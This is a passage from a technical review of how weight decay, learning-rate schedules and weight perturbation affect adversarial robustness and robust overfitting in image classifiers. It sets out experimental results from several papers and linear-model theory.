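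$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\|w\|\,y\,d(x)}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\!\big(1+e^{-\|w\|\,(y\,d(x)-\epsilon)}\big)$$

Adversarial training shifts every image by $\epsilon$ towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. Weight decay shrinks $\|w\|$, which flattens the loss so that images already on the correct side still influence the boundary. Too much weight decay makes the classifier underfit. If $\epsilon$ is too large, all the images end up on the wrong side and training becomes unstable.

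Galloway and colleagues tested weight decay on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. In an earlier published experiment, a single-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.25 of the pixel range had produced a 99% error rate. Galloway and colleagues reduced this to 59% with weight decay, while clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. Most of the improvement, 39 points, came from the starting weights, which were the average 3 minus the average 7, before any training. Strong L2 weight decay from a random start gave an error rate of 64%, so weight decay also helped on its own. Adversarial training did better against this attack, with an error rate of about 29%, but the resulting classifier failed when an attacker changed a few pixels completely.

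The CIFAR-10 experiments used a four-layer convolutional network and a weight decay of 1e-3. Weight decay usually raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 3 to 6 points at perturbation limits below 16/255 and lowered it at larger ones. This is weak evidence about standard training, because the procedure described for these networks seems to include 200 epochs of PGD training. Mądry and colleagues' much larger adversarially trained network was more accurate than the four-layer network up to a limit of about 40/255, five times the usual one. The results suggest that weight decay complements adversarial training, but they do not support preferring weight decay to it.

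### Weight decay and delayed robustness

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on clean CIFAR-10 images, continuing far beyond the point where test accuracy levels off. Its accuracy under PGD began to rise after about 10,000 updates and nearly matched its clean accuracy after 200,000. They call this delayed robustness, by analogy with grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

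Their explanation is geometric. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the image. They count the region boundaries that pass close to each image. This count falls late in training, as the boundaries move away from the images and gather near the decision boundary, so the network's response to small changes in an image becomes closer to linear.

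In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) cite Humayun and colleagues for the finding that weight decay postpones the effect, and mostly train without weight decay for that reason. The original evidence is less consistent. Humayun and colleagues' summary table lists a delay when weight decay rises from 0 to 1 in a small fully connected network on MNIST. Their main text describes a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in which weight decay delayed or hastened the movement of the boundaries, depending on its strength. An appendix reports that more weight decay delayed or removed it. All three passages refer to the same figure, whose caption names MNIST and which tracks region boundaries, not robust accuracy.

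Part of the late rise could also be an artefact of the attack. Long training without weight decay can inflate a network's scores enough to cause the PGD failure that Croce and Hein identified. Weight decay would then seem to postpone robustness only because it keeps the scores small. Artefacts cannot explain the whole rise, since Fahradyan and colleagues also found a late rise with AutoAttack. But on CIFAR-10 they used a perturbation limit of 0.0025 (about 0.6/255), less than a tenth of the usual one.

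These results are limited evidence about the usual recipes. Humayun and colleagues used the Adam optimiser throughout, and delayed robustness disappeared or came much later when they added batch normalisation, which the residual networks in most CIFAR-10 experiments contain. The results are still a further reason to doubt that robust accuracy is stable in standard training, since it can keep changing long after clean accuracy has stopped.

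### A comparison that would settle the matter

The closest thing to a matched experiment is in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which measured the size of the weights as weight decay was raised in steps. Larger values shrank the weights and improved generalisation but made the training data harder to fit, and at 1e-2 training failed completely. Even there, adversarially trained networks kept larger weights than standard ones. The paper's hypothesis is that a network needs large weights to fit perturbed images. If so, weight decay interferes more with fitting the data in adversarial training, which would favour the claim about the procedure. The paper leaves a full test of the hypothesis to larger experiments.

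A direct test would be to train one type of network on the same grid of settings with both standard and adversarial training. Five values of weight decay, two schedules and three random seeds would require 30 networks for each procedure. The standard runs would add less than a tenth to the total training time, because each adversarial run takes more than ten times as long.

Every network would then need a clean accuracy and an AutoAttack accuracy at several perturbation limits, perhaps 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The small limits keep the accuracy of standard networks from falling to near 0%. They also make it possible to compare the two kinds of network where their accuracies are similar, say around 50%, since a score near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

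If the robust accuracy of standard networks varied by several points across the grid while their clean accuracy stayed flat, robust accuracy would be sensitive to these settings regardless of the training method. If it varied no more than clean accuracy did, the sensitivity would come from adversarial training. Both could contribute, and the size of the variation at matched accuracies would show how much each does. The best and final checkpoints should be scored separately, because robust overfitting could make the final adversarially trained networks look sensitive even if the best ones were not.

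## Experiments on why the settings matter

Much of the schedule's effect on robust accuracy comes through robust overfitting, so most experiments on causes examine what happens to a network after its learning rate falls. In the most detailed account, Wang and colleagues treat PGD-AT as a game between two algorithms, a trainer that lowers the loss by changing the weights and an attacker that raises it by changing the images. In their account, a large cut in the learning rate makes the trainer too strong for the attacker, and the network memorises patterns that later make test images easier to attack. Other researchers have looked for the cause of robust overfitting in the distance between images and the decision boundary, or in the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

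### Cutting the learning rate at different times, or never

Wang and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs with a weight decay of 5e-4. With the usual tenfold learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150, robust accuracy climbed to 94.67% on the training images and fell on the test images. When they held the learning rate at 0.1, robust accuracy stayed roughly constant until the end. They also moved the cut to different epochs, and robust overfitting began right after it each time.

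Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the cut, dividing the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20. Robust overfitting grew steadily worse as the factor rose. Because these runs change only one part of the schedule, they are good evidence that a cut triggers robust overfitting in this set-up, but they don't show what the network learns after the cut.

### How a memorised feature could help an attacker

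For that, Wang and colleagues rely on a distinction that Ilyas and colleagues drew in 2019 between robust and non-robust features. A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

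A non-robust feature is correlated with a class across the data, but an attacker can add or remove it. Such features are often faint, fine-grained patterns.

When PGD alters a training photograph of a dog until the network classifies it as a cat, it adds faint patterns typical of cats. At a high learning rate, the network cannot fit this particular image and keeps misclassifying it. After the learning rate is cut, smaller updates allow a more intricate decision boundary around single images, and the network learns to classify the altered photograph as a dog. It also learns, falsely, that these faint cat patterns indicate a dog.

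The harm appears on test images, such as a photograph of a cat. Before the learning-rate cut, an attacker had to add patterns from another class to change the network's decision. After the cut, the attacker can also strengthen the faint cat patterns that the network associates with dogs. Wang and colleagues argue that PGD finds these patterns more easily because its search starts from a cat image.

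This explanation requires that altered training images contain patterns of the wrong class. To test this, Wang and colleagues took altered images that an adversarially trained network had misclassified, relabelled each with that wrong class, and continued with ordinary training on them. Although every label was wrong for the original photograph, the network classified more than 55% of clean test images correctly. With random labels, its accuracy dropped to about 10%, the level of guessing. The wrong labels must therefore have matched something in the images.

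One experiment measured memorisation by testing later versions of the network on altered training images that it had misclassified at epoch 60. Networks from epoch 150 onwards classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a learning-rate cut, and most of them correctly with one.

### Four tests of the account

Wang and colleagues added non-robust features to the training images by running PGD in reverse, making changes of at most 4/255 that lower the loss. They then trained for ten more epochs from the epoch-100 checkpoint, with random noise of the same size as a control. Stronger added features led to lower robust accuracy on test images, and the damage was much greater with a learning-rate cut than without one. Because changes that lower the loss point towards an image's correct class, the test shows that relying on fragile patterns is harmful after a cut, but not that false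 associations are harmful.

A second test looked for the shortcut itself. If an attacker no longer needs patterns of the wrong class, altered test images should contain fewer of them. Wang and colleagues attacked networks from later and later epochs and gave the successful images to the epoch-60 network. It assigned them to the same wrong class less often as robust overfitting progressed. However, perturbations usually transfer less well between networks that have become less similar, which would produce the same trend.

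The other two tests concern pairs of classes. If the network memorises dogs altered to look like cats, attacks should then make it mistake more test cats for dogs. For each pair, Wang and colleagues compared the rate of one error on training images before the cut with the rise in the opposite error on test images after it. The correlation grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero in the run without one. The table of test errors by true and predicted class also became more symmetric, as expected if errors in one direction lead to errors in the other. Their measure of asymmetry fell from at least 350 before the cut to 150 or less late in training.

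These class-pair results are the best evidence for the account, because it predicted an unusual pattern that appeared only with a learning-rate cut. The symmetry follows from the correlation, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The pattern may also have a simpler explanation. Cats and dogs look alike, so a network that overfits for any reason may make most of its new mistakes between such classes, including mistakes in the direction that used to be rare.

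The shortcut and class-pair tests gave almost the same results with cosine and linear schedules, which lower the learning rate gradually, so the pattern does not require a sudden cut in the rate.

### The strength of the attack

The account also predicts how robust overfitting should depend on the strength of the attack. Wang and colleagues varied the perturbation limit in training from 0, which is standard training, to 20/255. Robust overfitting was slight or absent for weak attacks, peaked at around 10/255 and then declined. In their explanation, weak attacks produce few non-robust features to memorise, and very strong attacks produce images that the network cannot fit even at a low learning rate.

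They argue that standard training tolerates a tenfold cut in the learning rate so well because, without an attacker, there are no altered images to memorise. The result for weak attacks is less convincing than it looks, because a network trained with little or no attack has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255 to lose. Its overfitting would look slight in a test at that limit whatever the cause.

Wang and colleagues also strengthened the attacker only after the learning-rate cut, to restore the balance between attacker and model. The table gives results for a PreActResNet-18 with weight averaging, always tested at 8/255.

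| Training limit after the cut | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 83.50 | 49.89 | 43.83 |
| 10/255 | 80.66 | 50.89 | 46.13 |
| 12/255 | 78.17 | 50.99 | 47.66 |
| 14/255 | 73.92 | 50.28 | 48.53 |
| 16/255 | 69.51 | 49.58 | 48.53 |

The fall from best to final checkpoint shrank from 6.1 points to 1.1, as predicted, but clean accuracy also dropped by 14 points. Almost anything that makes the training images harder to fit would reduce overfitting, so the result is consistent with the game account but also with other explanations.

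### Smaller cuts with weight averaging

If a large cut in the learning rate makes the trainer too strong, a smaller cut should do less harm. Wang and colleagues found that, with weight averaging, dividing the rate by 2 left only very slight overfitting, and the best checkpoint was better than with the usual factor of 10. They show this comparison as learning curves, but give numerical results for other factors on the same network.

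| Decay factor | Learning rate after the first cut | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.077 | 50.80 | 50.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 50.81 | 50.58 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 50.38 | 46.95 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 49.89 | 43.83 |

Reducing the factor from 10 to 1.3 raises the final checkpoint's robust accuracy by almost seven points and the best checkpoint's by less than one. It lowers clean accuracy at the end of training from 84.94% to 81.27%.

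Weight averaging probably matters a good deal here. In Rice and colleagues' sweep without averaging, halving the learning rate gave a best checkpoint 2.6 points worse than cutting it tenfold did. Averaging, like a cut, removes the jitter that large updates cause, so the learning rate can stay high.

### Overfitting before any cut

The SVHN results of Rice and colleagues contradict the simplest version of this explanation, in which overfitting starts when a learning-rate cut upsets the balance. Two of their SVHN runs overfitted before any cut. One used a starting rate of 0.01. The other limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, and its robust test error was already rising after the ninth epoch.

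Their suggested learning-rate threshold would reconcile the two accounts, since both runs could have started below it. It also fits most of Wang and colleagues' evidence. Under their cosine and linear schedules, overfitting appeared after about epoch 130, when the rate had fallen to roughly 0.03 and 0.05. Under this explanation, a cut matters only because it takes the rate below the threshold, and the game can be unbalanced from the start.

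The threshold is unlikely to be a single number, though. In Wang and colleagues' sweep, overfitting worsened gradually with the size of the learning-rate cut. The threshold also seems to depend on weight decay. In Pang and colleagues' learning curves, networks with a weight decay of 1e-4 or 2e-4 overfitted at a learning rate of 0.1, well before the first cut, whereas Wang and colleagues' network with a weight decay of 5e-4 trained at that rate without overfitting.

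One way to combine the two settings is to multiply them, since the product determines how fast weight decay shrinks the weights.

| Run | Weight decay | Learning rate | Product | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, no cut | 5e-4 | 0.1 | 5e-5 | None |
| Wang and colleagues, linear | 5e-4 | About 0.046 | 2.3e-5 | Begins |
| Pang and colleagues | 2e-4 | 0.1 | 2e-5 | Begins |
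| Wang and colleagues, cosine | 5e-4 | About 0.027 | 1.4e-5 | Begins |
| Pang and colleagues | 1e-4 | 0.1 | 1e-5 | Begins |
| Rice and colleagues, SVHN | 5e-4 | 0.01 | 5e-6 | Begins early |

In these runs, overfitting appears once the product of learning rate and weight decay falls to about 2e-5. Perhaps stronger decay erases memorised details faster than the network can accumulate them. The pattern was found after the fact in a handful of runs on different networks and datasets, and at least one run breaks it. Wang, Pang and colleagues' network trained without generated images started to overfit at a learning rate of about 0.18, a product of about 9e-5. They used TRADES and weight averaging, which may explain the exception.

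A proper test would train at several constant learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1 and repeat each run at several values of weight decay. Rice and colleagues varied the starting rate on CIFAR-10, but only between 0.06 and 0.5, and they cut the rate at epoch 100 in every run.

### Weight decay and memorisation

Wang and colleagues kept weight decay at 5e-4, so they did not test whether a lower value harms robustness by allowing more memorisation. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained a ResNet-34 on clean CIFAR-100 images after giving 20% of them wrong labels. A fixed weight decay of 8.9e-3 and a version of adaptive weight decay had both reached about 70% accuracy with correct labels, but the adaptive version was four percentage points more accurate with the wrong labels. Images with wrong labels tend to produce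 large gradients late in training, and the adaptive method strengthens the decay when gradients are large.

The way weight decay acts thus affects how much a network memorises false labels, which resemble the false associations in Wang and colleagues' account. But the experiment used standard training and did not measure robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues' gain from softening the labels of the hardest training images is also suggestive, since softer labels weaken the pressure to memorise, but they got it without varying weight decay.

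### Margins and the size of the weights

Pang and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay differently. They propose that a suitable value widens the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Their evidence is a set of plots for two WRN-34-10 networks, one trained with a weight decay of 1e-4 and the other with 5e-4. Each plot shows a two-dimensional slice of image space centred on one test image. One axis follows the perturbation that PGD-10 finds, and the other follows a random direction. Colours mark where the network's prediction is right or wrong. In the examples shown, the region of correct predictions around the image is larger at 5e-4.

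These slices are weak evidence. Each plot covers only two directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, and the boundary may be closer in a direction that PGD-10 did not find. The few images plotted may also not be typical of the 10,000 test images.

Even with more images, the claim would come close to restating the result. An image is robust at 8/255 if the network classifies it correctly and its distance to the boundary is more than 8/255. When robust accuracy under PGD-10 rises from 49.45% to 56.60%, as it did between these two weight decays, more images must have margins that withstand the attack. The informative question is why. It would help to know the whole distribution of margins for each value, and whether the margins differ before overfitting starts or only after it. (The formal results that connect weight decay to margins are a matter for theory.)

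Weight decay may improve robust accuracy by making the weights smaller. Adaptive weight decay shrank the weights on all six of Ghiasi and colleagues' datasets, but not in proportion to the gain in robust accuracy. On SVHN the weight norm fell 19-fold, from 102.1 to 5.4, for a gain of 2.9 points. On Flowers it fell by less than a third, for a gain of 6.9 points. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only rough.

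Small weights alone cannot explain weight decay's effect on robustness, because in many networks the weights can be rescaled without changing any prediction, for instance by multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, rescaled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by factors of 0.5 and 2 without changing its robustness. Weight decay must therefore change what the network computes or the path that training takes.

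### Adversarial weight perturbation

The third explanation concerns the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Training finds weights with low loss on the training images, but the loss on test images has a slightly different shape, so its low point is somewhere else. If the loss rises slowly around the trained weights (a flat minimum), this mismatch has little effect. If it rises steeply (a sharp minimum), the network can do well on training images and badly on test images.

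Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured flatness by moving a network's weights in a random direction and recording how fast the adversarial loss rose. They ran PGD again on each moved network. Earlier studies had found no clear link between flatness and robustness, but they had reused perturbations crafted on the original network, which underestimates the loss.

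Wu, Xia and Wang trained a PreActResNet-18 with the usual 200-epoch schedule and found that robust test accuracy was highest at epoch 103. The loss was flat around the weights until then and became steadily sharper afterwards. By the end, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. They saw the same trend with cosine and cyclic schedules, on two other networks and on two other datasets. Early stopping, TRADES and extra unlabelled data all gave flatter losses than plain PGD-AT, and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

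These are correlations, so they also intervened. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains the network to have a low loss even after a small worst-case change $v$ to its weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \xi \|\theta_l\|} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta + v,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i)$$

The limit applies to each layer $l$ separately and is relative to the size of that layer's weights. (Wu, Xia and Wang write $\gamma$ for $\xi$.) For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

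1. It perturbs the images with PGD, as in ordinary PGD-AT.
2. It moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch, with $\xi$ typically 0.005.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss at the moved weights.
4. It removes the weight perturbation and updates the original weights with that gradient.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds about 8% to the training time. On a PreActResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.79% to 55.39% at the best checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, with a larger $\xi$ of 0.01, it raised robust accuracy by about ten points, from 44.44% to 54.73%. On a WRN-34-10 at the best checkpoint, AWP added 1.4 points to PGD-AT under AutoAttack.

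The reported gain for TRADES on the same network is larger, at 3.1 points, but weight decay may account for some of it. The baseline's 53.08% is identical to the score of the TRADES model that Zhang and colleagues released, which they trained with a weight decay of 2e-4. Wu, Xia and Wang trained their own networks at 5e-4. Pang and colleagues' TRADES networks trained at 5e-4 scored between 53.5% and 54.6%, and using them as the baseline would reduce the gain to between 1.5 and 2.7 points.

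### Flat is not always robust

Flatness by itself did not guarantee robustness. The early-stopped network had the flattest loss of the methods compared but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it had not yet learned to resist attacks on the training images. With $\xi$ raised to 0.02, AWP gave the flattest loss of all, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random changes to the weights, used in place of worst-case ones, flattened the loss only when they were more than half the size of the weights. Changes that large made the network hard to train, and robust accuracy dropped.

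*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly reports that small weight perturbations improved the best checkpoint somewhat, while large ones made it considerably worse. It concludes that AWP works mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, which agrees with Wu, Xia and Wang's runs, where the gain was much larger at the last checkpoint than at the best one.

Stutz and colleagues measured the flatness of the loss numerically instead of relying on plots. Their average-case measure is the rise in adversarial loss after a random change to the weights, up to half the size of each layer's weights. Their worst-case measure uses a much smaller change, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. Across all their CIFAR-10 models, the average-case measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images. The worst-case measure had a correlation of only 0.54,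 although AWP trains against a worst-case change. The table shows some of their ResNet-18 runs, with robust error under AutoAttack. Lower values of either measure mean a flatter loss at the end of training.

| Run | Robust error, final | Robust error, early stopping | Average-case measure | Worst-case measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 62.8 | 54.6 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight decay | 58.1 | 54.8 | 0.50 | 3.93 |
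| Cyclic schedule | 53.6 | 53.6 | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 53.6 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 56.9 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Weight averaging | 60.0 | 53.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |

In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, the weight decay run and the cyclic learning-rate run both ended with a much flatter loss and a lower robust error than the baseline. With early stopping, however, the weight decay run was no better than the baseline, and the cyclic run was only one point better, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.6 points for a single result on their 1,000 test images. The benefit that accompanied flatness in these two runs therefore appeared almost entirely at the end of training.

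This does not explain the effect of weight decay that Pang and colleagues found, because they measured that effect, 3.5 to 5.8 points, at the best checkpoint. The two papers' runs may also cover different ranges of weight decay. Stutz and colleagues give their baseline's weight decay as 0.005, ten times the usual value. That may be a misprint for 0.0005, but either way their baseline has at least as much decay as the better of Pang and colleagues' networks.

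### Did weight decay or the schedule act through flatness?

Neither study shows that flatness itself improves robustness. Both found that changing a setting alters flatness and robustness together, which would also happen if flatness were a by-product of less overfitting. Wu, Xia and Wang compared AWP with stronger L2 regularisation, using Rice and colleagues' value of 5e-3. AWP beat early-stopped PGD-AT, but the stronger penalty did not. AWP therefore does something that extra weight decay does not, at least at that strength. The paper also reports that AWP produced smaller weights in the deeper layers, so the two methods' effects may partly overlap.

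Testing AWP at both weight decay values would be more informative. If low weight decay hurts because it leads to sharp minima, AWP should recover most of the lost robust accuracy at 1e-4 and add much less at 5e-4. If the gap between 1e-4 and 5e-4 stayed the same with AWP, weight decay would have to work in some other way. The equivalent test for the schedule is to run AWP with and without the learning-rate cut and check whether AWP removes the difference in robust accuracy at the final checkpoint.

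Flatness and memorisation may also describe the same process, since a network that bends its decision boundary around individual training images is likely to be sensitive to small changes in its weights. Wang and colleagues add a loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to those of its weight average. When the learning rate was cut tenfold, this term flattened the loss and raised the final AutoAttack accuracy from 43.83% to 48.98%. They interpret the improvement as a sign of less memorisation, but it fits the flatness explanation equally well.

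## What theory predicts

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights, but smaller weights alone do not make a classifier more robust. This can be shown for a linear classifier because its worst-case perturbation has an exact formula. Theory for deep networks needs stronger assumptions, and much of it concerns training on clean images.

### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives an image $x$ the score $w \cdot x$ and predicts the class from its sign. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ does most damage by moving every pixel the full distance against its weight. Pixel $i$ then costs the classifier $\epsilon|w_i|$, and the total cost is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values:

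$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \epsilon\|w\|_1$$

The worst-case logistic loss is therefore $\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$, and no PGD is necessary to find it.

In a two-input example, the image is $x = (0.04, 0.02)$, the label is $+1$ and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.0314 (8/255). The weights $(1, 0)$ give a clean margin of 0.04 and a worst-case margin of $0.04 - 0.0314 = 0.0086$. The weights $(1, 1)$ give a larger clean margin, 0.06, but their L1 norm is 2, so the worst-case margin is $0.06 - 0.0628 = -0.0028$. The attack succeeds because the second input is smaller than the perturbation limit, so the attacker can reverse its sign.

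Multiplying either set of weights by a positive number multiplies all its margins by that number and changes no prediction, with or without an attack. However, multiplying $(1, 0)$ by 100 raises the worst-case margin to 0.86 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.35, so training without weight decay tends to inflate the weights even when this doesn't improve robustness. Weight decay can improve a linear classifier's predictions only by changing the direction of its weights.

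### How weight decay changes the direction

Strong weight decay keeps the weights, and therefore all the margins, close to zero. The logistic loss is almost a straight line near zero, so every training image has the same influence and training maximises the average worst-case margin. As weight decay approaches zero, the weights grow until nearly all the loss comes from the image with the smallest margin, and training maximises that smallest margin instead.

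Suppose the training set contains two images labeled $+1$, A $= (0.10, 0.02)$ and B $= (0.04, 0.05)$. Under very strong decay, each weight is proportional to its input's average over the two images minus $\epsilon$, or zero if that average is below $\epsilon$. The averages are 0.07 and 0.035, so the weights point along $(0.0386, 0.0036)$. As decay approaches zero, the best direction is $(1, 2)$, which gives A and B equal worst-case margins. The table scales both sets of weights to length 1 and tests them on the earlier image, $(0.04, 0.02)$.

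| Weight decay | Direction | Worst-case margin, A | Worst-case margin, B | Clean margin, test image | Worst-case margin, test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | (1, 0.09) | 0.067 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.0075 |
| Vanishing | (1, 2) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.036 | −0.0064 |

Both classifiers resist the attack on both training images and classify the clean test image correctly, but only the one with strong decay resists the attack on the test image. With vanishing decay, image B alone makes the classifier rely mostly on the second input. The numbers were chosen to make the two limits disagree, and other images could favour weak decay.

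Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, analysed this effect in adversarially trained logistic regression. Each example's inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and its label is the sign of the first input. The researchers derived exact limits for the robust and standard error as the number of inputs and the number of examples grow in a fixed ratio, and simulations with 1,000 examples followed the predicted trend. With eight times as many inputs as examples, robust error on new data rose substantially when they reduced the L2 penalty far past the point where the classifier resisted attacks on all its training examples. Keeping a larger penalty or stopping early avoided this rise.

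This is robust overfitting in a model with no wrong labels to memorise. Ordinary perturbations can still act like noise, because some move an example across the true boundary (about 8% of examples at the limit of 0.1 in these simulations). Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the training with perturbations that never cross the boundary, and the results hardly changed. Memorising false associations, which Wang and colleagues studied in deep networks, may be only one cause of robust overfitting.

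Their explanation is that a stronger penalty gives sparser weights, with a lower ratio of L1 to L2 norm (1 for the weights $(1, 0)$ and 1.41 for $(1, 1)$). In the simulations the ratio tracked robust error closely, but the link from the penalty to sparsity is a conjecture. That link probably also depends on the true rule being sparse, which their analysis assumes. The proofs use the exact formula for the worst perturbation, which is not available for deep networks.

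### Does robust error gain more than standard error?

In the logistic model, the penalty lowered both standard and robust error. Donhauser and colleagues found a sharper difference in linear regression, where they trained with an L2 penalty on unperturbed, noise-free data and tested under attack. The attack could only change inputs in directions that leave the correct answer unchanged.

They split the error in the learned weights into a part $a$ along the true weights and a part $b$ at right angles to them. The standard risk is $a^2 + b^2$, and the robust risk is

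$$a^2 + (1+\epsilon^2)\,b^2 + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\, b^2\,(a^2+b^2)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation. The attacker can exploit only $b$. Raising the penalty pulls all the weights towards zero, which shrinks $b$ and increases $a$. If a stronger penalty changes $a^2$ from 0.25 to 0.36 and $b^2$ from 0.25 to 0.16, standard risk rises from 0.50 to 0.52, while robust risk at $\epsilon = 0.4$ falls from 0.77 to 0.73.

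When inputs far outnumber examples, the best penalty in this model is zero for standard risk, but for robust risk it is positive and grows with the ratio of inputs to examples. This matches the pattern in Pang and colleagues' networks, where weight decay changed robust accuracy by several points and clean accuracy hardly at all. But the logistic model is closer to adversarial training, and in that model the penalty reduced both errors. Gowal and colleagues' results resemble the logistic model's at low weight decay, since removing weight decay lowered their network's clean and robust accuracy.

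These results compare a penalised solution with only one perfect fit to the training data, the one that gradient descent finds. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether other perfect fits would be more robust. For standard risk, some perfect fits are known to do as well as any method can.

### A penalty that matches the attack

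Weight decay penalises the L2 norm of the weights, but a per-pixel attack on a linear model lowers the score in proportion to their L1 norm, which an L2 penalty limits only loosely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so weights with an L2 norm of 1 have an L1 norm of 1 if only one weight is nonzero and about 55 if all are equal in size. At 8/255, the attack lowers the score by 0.03 in the first case and 1.74 in the second.

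In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) worked out which penalty suits which attack for linear classifiers on Gaussian data. They split robust error, as the TRADES analysis does, into standard error and boundary error, the share of examples that the classifier gets right only when there is no attack. For per-pixel attacks, the boundary error depends on the learned weights only through their angle to the true weights and the ratio of their L1 to L2 norm. The overall scale of the weights cancels, as in the two-input example.

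They tuned the strength of each penalty separately before comparing them. With few examples and a large perturbation limit, an L1 penalty gave a lower robust error than an L2 penalty, mainly because its boundary error was smaller. With no attack, they expected an L2 penalty to do best on such data. As the limit grew, the best penalty moved smoothly from L2 through intermediate penalties to L1. A separate bound on the gap between training and test error is consistent with this shift, since it contains a term proportional to $\epsilon$ times the largest L1 norm that the penalty allows.

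Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that regularisation, including implicit choices such as when to stop training, matters more in adversarial training than in standard training. Their evidence concerns the type of penalty at its best strength, so it gives little indication of how much accuracy a network loses when $\lambda$ is 2.5 times too small, which the weight decay sweeps test.

The penalty and input size are also linked in networks. When Galloway and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with weight decay, the vulnerability of their standard-trained networks no longer grew with input size. Weight decay works quite differently in networks that use batch normalisation.

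### The effective learning rate

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's signal to a fixed spread, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by ten leaves the network's output the same. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that an L2 penalty on such scale-invariant weights cannot make the network's function simpler, because the weights can shrink to any size without changing its predictions.

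It does change how fast training moves. If the weights are $\alpha$ times as long, their gradient is $\alpha$ times smaller, because the same small change now makes less difference to their direction. Write the weights as $w = \alpha u$, where $u$ has length 1. The gradient step $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla L(w)$, with learning rate $\eta$, becomes

$$u \leftarrow u - \frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}\,\nabla L(u)$$

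The output depends only on the direction of the weights, $u = w/\|w\|$, which is updated at an effective learning rate of $\eta/\|w\|^2$. Doubling the length of the weights cuts this rate to a quarter. Weight decay shortens the weights and so speeds up learning.

The length itself settles at a balance. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is at right angles to the weights, so every gradient step makes them a little longer, as in Pythagoras' theorem, and weight decay makes them shorter. Let $g$ be the size of the gradient for weights of length 1. Without momentum, and ignoring the tiny term in $(\eta\lambda)^2$, one step gives

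$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 \approx (1-2\eta\lambda)\,\|w_t\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2 g^2}{\|w_t\|^2}$$

The two effects cancel when $\|w\|^4 = \eta g^2/(2\lambda)$. Each step then turns the weights through an angle of about $\eta g/\|w\|^2$, which equals $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. The gradient size has dropped out, so at equilibrium the learning rate and weight decay alone determine how fast the weights rotate. (van Laarhoven prints the equilibrium rate as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, which must be a slip, because the formulas for the effective rate and the weight length combine to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.)

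Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Spherical Motion Dynamics* that the weights approach this balance if $g$ changes slowly. They gave the angle with momentum $\mu$ as $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda/(1+\mu)}$. At a fixed learning rate, the angles measured in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet agreed well with this formula.

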